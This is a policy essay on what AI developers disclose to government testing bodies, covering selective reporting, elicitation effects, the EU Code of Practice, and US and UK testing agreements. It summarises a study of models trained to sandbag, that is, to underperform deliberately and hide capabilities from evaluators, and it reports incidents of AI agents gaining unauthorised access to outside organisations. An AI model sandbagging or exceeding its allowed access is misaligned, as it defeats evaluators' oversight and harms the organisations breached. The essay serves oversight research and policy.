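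Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and reports three that the model passed. It can do this whenever the model passes at least three of the ten, which a safe model almost always does and a dangerous one does 94.5% of the time. The same three passes are now only about 1.06 times as likely to be reported for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 19%.

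The evaluator therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran. If she learned that the model also passed the other seven, the ten passes would favour "safe" by about 613 to 1, whereas seven failures would make the full results overwhelming evidence of danger. Real tests of one model share prompts, tools and mistakes, so ten real passes would be much weaker evidence than the 613 to 1 figure suggests, but the three situations would rank in the same order.

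A developer that ran one test ten times with different settings and reported the best three runs has made the same kind of selection. But a developer that chose the three most relevant tests before seeing any results has done nothing misleading, and the ratio of 6.9 to 1 still applies. The evaluator should therefore ask when and how the developer chose what to report, as well as how many tests it ran. Kaur compares the problem to early drug approvals, when regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Regulators later required researchers to fix the size and design of a trial in advance. AISI similarly preregisters its own tests, but this can't reveal what a developer left out of its internal results.

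*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a similar problem, in which a salesman holds a known number of facts about a product but the buyer has time to take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. The buyer can reason this way because he knows how many facts there are. An evaluator who receives three results without knowing how many exist can't draw the same conclusion about the missing ones.

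### How to read silence

A well-known argument from economics implies that an evaluator should assume the worst when a developer doesn't share a result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie.

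Suppose a seller says his box holds at least six apples. A buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number, since buyers would pay only for the smallest number consistent with a vaguer statement. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data. Economists call this "unraveling". The seller with the best product speaks first, which gives the next best a reason to speak, until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking.

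The argument depends on several conditions that testing agreements often fail to meet. If they did meet them, disclosure rules would be almost unnecessary. Developers with good internal results would share them, those with middling results would follow, and a testing body could assume that any missing results were bad.

#### The evaluator may not know what the developer holds

Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers still keep quiet about facts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

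An invented example shows how much freedom this gives a developer. Suppose an internal safety test produces a score from 0 to 100, where every score is equally likely and higher is better. The evaluator assumes a silent developer has the average score of all the developers that would be silent. In that average, developers that never ran the test count as 50, the overall average.

- If she is certain that the developer ran the test, silence unravels completely and she should assume a score near 0.
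- If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer ran it, a developer with a score below about 24 does better by staying silent.
- If she thinks the chance is 50%, the cut-off rises to about 41.

In the last case, a developer with a score of 30 gains by saying nothing, since the evaluator will assume a score of 41. An evaluator who always assumed the worst would make the opposite mistake, because most silent developers would not have run the test.

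When a developer doesn't report a test score, an evaluator may not know whether the developer withheld the score or never ran the test. The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a list of all the tests the developer ran, without the scores. Such a list reveals little confidential information and shows which missing scores come from tests that were run. This depends on the list being complete, but a developer that promises a full list and then leaves out a test has made a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent.

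#### Disclosure may be costly

Grossman limits the apple argument to facts that sellers can communicate, and buyers can check, with negligible burden. A developer's test reports may contain trade secrets or hazardous biology, and they take staff time to prepare. Suppose the evaluator knows that every developer has run the test, but sharing the score harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would. Developers that score below 20 will then stay silent. Their average score is 10, which is also what a developer with a score of 20 would have left after the harm of sharing is subtracted. If the harm is equivalent to losing 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, including some developers with above-average scores.

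When a developer withholds information, that is weaker evidence of a bad result if the information is sensitive. A developer that withholds the details of a virology test may be protecting the public, but that explanation is much less plausible if it withholds the number of questions, and the evaluator then has better reason to be suspicious.

#### The claim may be impossible to check, and silence may have no price

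Grossman contrasts a claim about the number of apples in a box, which can be checked by counting, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's attestation that its internal results raised no serious concerns is vague in the same way. If good and bad developers can both make this statement without risk, the evaluator learns nothing from it and little from a developer's failure to make it.

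The argument also requires the receiver to act on her suspicion. The apple buyer pays less for an unlabelled box. A testing body under a voluntary agreement can write that it has low confidence in its findings, but it doesn't set the developer's revenue and can't block the release. If the report is secret, customers and investors can't respond to the missing information either. For these reasons, the economic argument gives little reason to expect developers to share enough without a specific request. It is more useful for deciding what the request should contain: a complete list of what exists, claims precise enough to check, and a reason for each refusal.

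### Measured effects of access and elicitation

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued from a review of earlier research that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors who can only send queries have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses bias the result. These auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

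Several later experiments quantify parts of this argument. They mostly vary access or elicitation rather than the documents evaluators receive. They therefore show how wrong a test can be without the right conditions, but don't directly measure how much of that error a developer could prevent by sharing information.

#### Refusals

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI researchers ran on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, before its release. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the standard model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply with requests and to do well at biology scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

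The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of refusals, because the second version had also received extra training in biology and web browsing. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across their biology tests to browsing and to the model no longer refusing.

In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the hacking tasks, and none of the extra elicitation methods that Wallace and colleagues tried raised its score by more than four percentage points. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot from the refusal rate on each test, which every developer has. If the rate is close to zero, refusals probably don't explain a low score, and testing a helpful-only version would add little. The score is almost useless as a measure of ability when the refusal rate is high.

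#### Time and computing power

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that changes in elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than changes in model version. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured one component of elicitation on newer models by varying the number of tokens a model could use on each task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a larger budget lets it work for longer.

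The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task, and in half of them it learned whether each submitted answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest usually used in published tests to the larger one the researchers allowed.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
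|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

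The results vary a lot around the averages. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a spread of 11 points either way. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told that they were wrong and 8.3 points without this feedback. The scoring was also generous, since one correct submission among many counted as a success.

The hacking result may be more important for government testers. McFadyen and colleagues also drew on earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at that limit. The researchers found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder problems. A testing body that uses the same budget every year could therefore underestimate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

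A model that runs out of tokens won't necessarily do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a model that hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, another set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit made almost no difference. An evaluator who saw only the interrupted runs would probably have expected more tokens to help. A developer that has already run similar tasks with larger token budgets can tell her whether the extra cost is worthwhile, which matters when she has a week and a fixed sum to spend.

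#### Models that hide what they can do

The hardest case is a model that deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI staged between two teams. One team prepared five models, two that hid their abilities in some tests and three that were harmless but behaved oddly. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the models had been trained.

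In the first phase, the testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Guessing by coin flip would have averaged two and a half correct classifications. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, and they classified two correctly.

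Further training restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it also improved some of the harmless ones, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do. She can train it and record the higher score without settling why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend a similar approach to developers for the short term.

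The experiment used one team of testers and built its sandbaggers from a single base model, so it can't supply a detection rate for the Bayes calculation. The researchers also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, which may make them easier or harder to expose than models that came to underperform by accident. They compare the set-up to a malicious developer trying to fool its evaluators. Such a developer would lie about the training history too, so the tester would need to be able to train the model herself or have records she could check. If an honest developer had created the problem by accident, its account of the training could point her to the cause before she used any of her 240 hours.

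## How much standards and EU law ask developers to share

Developers have little reason to share everything unless someone makes a specific request. The most detailed official list of such requests is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers should handle the "systemic" risks of their most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of its working groups. The Code is voluntary, and a developer that signs it makes commitments to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act.

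### What the Code requires for outside evaluators

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment. Appendix 3.5 requires it to use qualified independent evaluators alongside its own staff. It can go without the independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A new flagship model will rarely meet the first condition, because it would have to score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't affect the risk.

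An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. A government body such as AISI appears to qualify, but the developer chooses whom to appoint. A company could therefore meet the requirement by appointing a private firm, and tell AISI much less.

Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluation teams should receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to outsiders:

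- "Adequate" access to the model. As appropriate, this includes its internal activations, gradients, raw output scores and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model.
- Information, including the model specification, the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the test method.
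- Enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including help with finding software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower a score.

Twenty business days is four working weeks, which would cover both automated tests and the manual work that follows them. AISI estimated in 2024 that these take two to four weeks together. That would leave little or no time for the several weeks of expert probing that AISI reserves for worrying results. The Code gives the figure as an example, so a developer that allowed 15 business days would not automatically be in breach, but it would have to be ready to justify the shorter period to the AI Office.

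Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 set standards for the tests themselves. Under Appendix 3.2, elicitation must be at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model, and must match the tools and scaffolding the developer expects the model to have in use. It must also minimise the risk that the model sandbags. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of how well the safeguards work, including under attack. These tests must take into account whether anyone has already got around the safeguards.

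Outside evaluators can't meet these standards without the developer's help. They need to know which tools the finished product will have, and the developer may be the only one who knows about earlier successful attacks. The list of information in Appendix 3.4 doesn't include safeguards, even though evaluators need a description of them to do the work in Appendix 3.3.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. This access includes both versions' chains of thought, where available. Models that are no riskier than an assessed one are again exempt.

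Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. But Measure 3.5 doesn't entitle these evaluators to any documents.

### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office receives more documents than the evaluators do. By the time a developer releases a model, it must send the AI Office a Model Report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send most of the report up to 15 business days later.

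The report includes the system prompt, all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, the methods behind them, and a description of every safety measure and its limitations. It also describes the access and other resources outside evaluators received, or the evaluators can send this information themselves, so the AI Office can judge how open a developer was with them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive material.

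Developers must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaved in 10% of its runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples showed it. With 29 samples, the chance would fall to about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

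Developers also send incident reports to the AI Office. If a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send an initial report on the harm and the chain of events. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### What counts as "appropriate"

Charnock and colleagues object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, though the Code's glossary does define the word. It says a measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice or the state of the art, or goes beyond both. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes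 further than best practice.

These definitions rank methods without naming any, so a developer can't use them to find out whether, for example, a test of hacking ability calls for log-probabilities. They also make best practice depend on the companies' own opinion, so sharing little could count as best practice if developers generally accepted that evaluators need little information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

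The Code's opening principles partly guard against this by stating that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Other words in Appendix 3.4 add to the uncertainty. The glossary doesn't define "adequate", but it defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. The phrase "including, as appropriate" could therefore mean that evaluators should normally get every item on the list, or that the developer can leave out items it considers unsuitable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, introduces the access items with "e.g." in its summary of the Code, which fits the second reading.

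Charnock and colleagues believe their three access levels correspond to the Code's ranking, with AL1 matching best practice, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 more innovative methods. They expect the standards to change over time. If their interpretation is right, the Code's opening principles imply that developers should often provide at least AL2.

The access levels match the Code's text only loosely, however. Appendix 3.4 mentions relevant training data, whereas AL2 requires only lists of topics. The appendix also lists gradients (AL3) in the same sentence as the chain of thought (AL1). The risk and the test method determine which of these items an evaluator needs, so a developer can't show that it complied with the Code just by naming an access level.

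The AI Office is still working on related questions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence. In a call for participants, the Commission also asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

### The difference between the Code and the AI Act

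The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have signed the Code. The Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so a developer that breaks a commitment in the Code doesn't automatically break the law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign. The Code itself, however, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.4 would at least weaken its easiest defence if the AI Office investigated.

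The AI Office has had enforcement powers under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and a company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

These powers don't directly help a testing body in Britain or the United States. Developers send their information to the AI Office, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover it. A developer could give the AI Office complete test results and still give AISI only a summary.

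### The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers after two incidents in summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies the day before its powers took effect, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

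Later in August, the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the demand to the news site that published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but didn't name the companies.

In October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests. The two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Without knowing what was missing, outsiders can't tell whether the companies had held back important facts or the AI Office just had further questions. The AI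 Office could follow up with a legal demand, which a testing body under a voluntary agreement can't do.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

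The companies may have a defence because the AI Act exempts research activities, and some legal experts doubt that it covers the two incidents, since both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but that doesn't settle how far the research exemption extends.

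The dispute is about when a developer's legal duties begin. The Code supports an early start, since it covers risk management during development both before and after release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the exemption covers all work on a model before release, the AI Office may be unable to demand information about the model when testing bodies most need it. Voluntary agreements would then remain the main way for a government to get that information in time.

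### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

Evaluators and researchers have also written their own standards, which have no legal force. One is AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

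This wording sensibly makes the amount of access depend on the claim being tested. But the developer and the evaluator still have to agree on what is sufficient, and Charnock and colleagues criticise both AEF-1 and the Code for not stating concretely when each kind of access is necessary. A developer that falls short of AEF-1 faces no penalty unless it has contracted to follow it. The standard could still save time by leaving the two sides fewer terms to negotiate.

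In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are different from the similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so a testing agreement that promised either would deserve suspicion.

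The levels don't bind anyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. A developer that refused an audit could then lose a contract.

Agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of the same people wrote them. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel helped lead the drafting of the Code and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Conrad Stosz, the lead author of AEF-1, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both that paper and the one that proposes AL1 to AL3.

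### Comparison by item

The table compares what the Code provides for evaluators and the AI Office with the kinds of access Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors. It omits AEF-1 because that standard's access requirement depends on what the evaluator is testing.

| Item | Code: evaluators before release | Code: evaluators after release | Code: AI Office | Brundage and colleagues: auditors |
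|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model variants | Version with the fewest safety measures, chain of thought and internals, as appropriate | Most capable version on the market and its least restricted counterpart, with chains of thought | Description of the versions released or in use | Checkpoints, related versions and helpful-only models |
| Training data | Relevant data, as appropriate | Nothing | High-level description | Training data and information about training processes |
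| Internal results | Test sets and past results, as appropriate | Nothing | All relevant results and methods, with at least five samples from each evaluation | Internal documents, including incident reports |
| Safeguards | Not listed, but necessary for the required tests | No documents | Description of all safety measures and their limitations | System logs and monitoring dashboards |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No set period | Report due by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Periodic assessments, with monitoring between them |

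The Code gives evaluators a stronger claim than the AI Office to the training data itself, at least where the data are relevant to a test, but a weaker claim to internal results and information about safeguards. Appendix 3.4 doesn't specifically entitle evaluators to transcripts of the developer's own tests, and it doesn't require the developer to tell them about changes after their work ends. The developer must, however, send the AI Office an updated report after changes that undermine the developer's case that the risks are acceptable.

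A testing agreement that copied only the Code's provisions for evaluators would therefore miss some of the most useful items. A government would do better to take the model variants and the 20 business days from Appendix 3.4, and the test results, random samples, safeguard descriptions and updates from the rules for the Model Report. It should ask for these documents at the start of testing rather than on release day.

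## What the US and UK agreements say about information

Outside the EU, what a developer has to tell a testing body depends largely on the wording of their agreement. Most of the text of the US agreements is secret. The British government has published three memoranda with developers, but they are short and general, and only a few sentences in each concern AISI. Readers of such texts have to distinguish sentences that commit a developer to handing something over from those that only express a hope.

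### Eight questions for reading an agreement

- What must the developer share? If the agreement names items, such as the system prompt and a list of active filters, both sides can see when one is missing. A phrase like "relevant technical information" gives them nothing to check against.
- Which models does it cover? "Major new models" could exclude an upgrade, a model that only the developer's own staff use, or an old model with a new tool.
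- When is the information due? If the deadline depends on the release date, the information may arrive after the testers have finished.
- Who decides what is relevant? If the developer decides, testers may never learn that a useful document exists.
- How does the testing body hear about changes? Without a rule on this, a developer can retrain the model after the test and leave the testers to find out for themselves.
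- Who else may see the material? The answer could include other agencies, contractors and foreign testing bodies. A short list protects trade secrets, but it could also stop CAISI from showing a document to AISI when both are testing the same model.
- What may the testing body publish? It matters whether the developer can edit or delay a report, and whether testers may state that they asked for something and didn't get it.
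- What happens if the developer sends nothing? The consequence can be mild, such as having to give a written reason.

A commitment is clearest when it names who will do what, and by when. The verb and its object both affect how much a party has promised. "Will provide" commits a party to something, while "may include" and "intends to" leave it free to do nothing. "Will explore" sounds firmer, but a single meeting would satisfy it. A vague object can weaken a promise even when the verb is firm. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would share information on managing AI risks with governments and others, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Almost any briefing would fulfil that promise.

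An agreement's legal force is separate from its precision. If a voluntary memorandum said that the developer would send the system prompt ten working days before testing starts, no court would enforce it, but both sides would know if the developer had failed to do so. By contrast, a binding contract to share information "as appropriate" could be almost impossible to breach.

### The agreements with the American testing body

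According to NIST, the memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 were to give the American institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. This partly answers which models are covered and when, but only for access. NIST's announcement also mentions joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. That research would be hard to do without discussing the companies' safeguards, but the announcement doesn't commit either company to describing them.

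NIST declined to release the memoranda themselves, with a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The public therefore can't tell whether the memoranda contain a detailed list of information or no list. They may also be out of date, since the parties had renegotiated them by May 2026.

The May 2026 announcement links information-sharing to voluntary product improvements and to the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. Product improvements mostly require testers to give information to the developer, so a developer could tell CAISI very little about its model and still take part in a kind of "information-sharing". NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with weaker safeguards, but this describes a practice that the agreements may not require.

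The announcement gives more detail about who else may be involved. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. It is unclear whether a developer's documents can circulate as widely. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which may also have increased the number of people who read those documents. An agreement that named only the Commerce Department would not have prepared a developer for this change.

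The announcement of the new agreements was hard to find for a time because the Commerce Department removed its page about them within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is public in full, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can:

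- consult the government on whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The definition of a covered model depends on hacking ability. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

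Under the text, the 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release that CGTN (2026) and other outlets reported as the end point. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would be within the terms. The EU's Code suggests 20 business days for testing, which take at least 26 calendar days. Testers could just fit these in if the developer allowed all 30 days, but they would need to have everything ready almost as soon as access began.

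The order contains no explicit request for information from developers beyond the model itself. The consultation comes closest, because the government would almost certainly need some facts about an unfinished model to decide whether it is covered. But the text doesn't specify which facts, and the developer could perhaps satisfy the agencies by letting them run their own benchmark. The only test results mentioned in the order are the government's, which agencies share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The confidentiality terms also concern how the government protects and uses the models it receives.

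President Biden's 2023 executive order went further on this point by requiring companies to share safety test results with the government, but the Trump administration repealed it. An earlier draft of the 2026 order may also have gone further. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that the draft would ask developers to keep the government updated on incoming models and to offer access to their infrastructure. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive change from the version Trump had declined to sign less than two weeks earlier was a cut in the access period from 90 days to 30. ITPro may have been describing a different draft, or loosely paraphrasing clauses that remained in the final order.

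The order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that developers that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine says the government might use the early review to impose "soft mandates".

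The government also had stronger tools. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A developer deciding how much to tell the government would probably remember this. The pressure may lead developers to disclose more than the order asks for, but it works case by case and gives testers no list to work from.

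### What reporters learned of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It has not published the text, and it later declined, after a lawsuit, to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

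In Axios' *Scoop*, people briefed on those meetings say the framework covers closed models (those whose internals the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition, so a developer can't tell from the text alone whether its next model is covered and has to ask the government.

Other reported terms cover security during the 30-day review by limiting which employees can use a model, requiring high-security storage, and calling for detailed access logs. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review. This could bring in more expertise, but a document about the safeguards might reach one reviewer and not another who is trying to work out why the model refused a request. A good agreement would name one person to receive the material and pass it on.

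These terms mostly restrict what the government does with a model. They may indirectly encourage disclosure, because a developer that trusts the government to protect its model has less reason to fear sharing its documents. But in the reported terms, the government doesn't ask for the developer's internal test results, a description of its training data or an account of its safeguards. The framework could contain an information clause that no reporter has described.

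Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tested model more likely to resemble the released one, but leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find. Because time is short, testers would benefit from receiving a description of the tools and filters some weeks before the model, but the reported terms set no date for that.

Participation in the framework is voluntary, as it is under the order. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That gives a company a reason to share something, but the company could please officials with an impressive briefing that leaves out its worst test results.

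The companies have since made more specific promises about private auditors. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a two-page accord on internal safety controls. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an external auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's controls work, and a board committee at the company should receive the auditor's reports. Mascellino mentions no duty to send those reports to a testing body or to give the auditor any particular information.

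In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. The hiring deadline at least shows that companies will accept a precise date in a voluntary accord that cannot be enforced in court.

### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, has published memoranda with three developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) dates from February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) from July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) from December. All three deal mainly with economic growth, science and the use of AI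 in public services. The table shows the parts that are relevant to testing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with AISI | "Will continue" joint research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" expanding the existing partnership | "Will deepen" existing work |
| Information | Data on how people use its models, as one of several areas to explore | "May include" a new technical information-sharing programme | "Enhanced technical information exchange" on capabilities and their effects |
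| Access to models for AISI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The Anthropic memorandum is the vaguest on information about models. The usage data come from the company's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its AI in the economy. The government could use these data to forecast changes in employment, but a tester couldn't use them to find out why a model refused her questions.

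The only firm commitment in the "technical information exchange" section of OpenAI's memorandum is that the two sides "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks. The next sentence mentions an information-sharing programme, but only after the words "may include", so OpenAI could drop the programme and still comply with the memorandum.

Google DeepMind made the firmest promises. Its memorandum lists three subjects for information exchange: signs that AI progress is accelerating, economic effects, and emerging security risks. The first two concern the direction of the field more than the model under test. The third could cover known vulnerabilities in a particular model, though the text doesn't specify this. The memorandum's terms "enhanced" and "priority" are also hard to check. "Enhanced" implies an improvement on an earlier exchange, which the memorandum doesn't describe. "Priority"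 could mean that AISI gets access before the public, before other evaluators, or only before less favoured partners.

The Google DeepMind memorandum also has the most detailed general terms. One rules out exchanging personal data without a separate data-sharing agreement. A developer's records of real misuse often include users' conversations, so AISI might need such an agreement to read them. Under another term, taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in future procurement. This removes a possible reward for openness, but it also makes the company's hopes of selling to the government less likely to influence its relationship with AISI. That risk is real because the same document proposes exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer.

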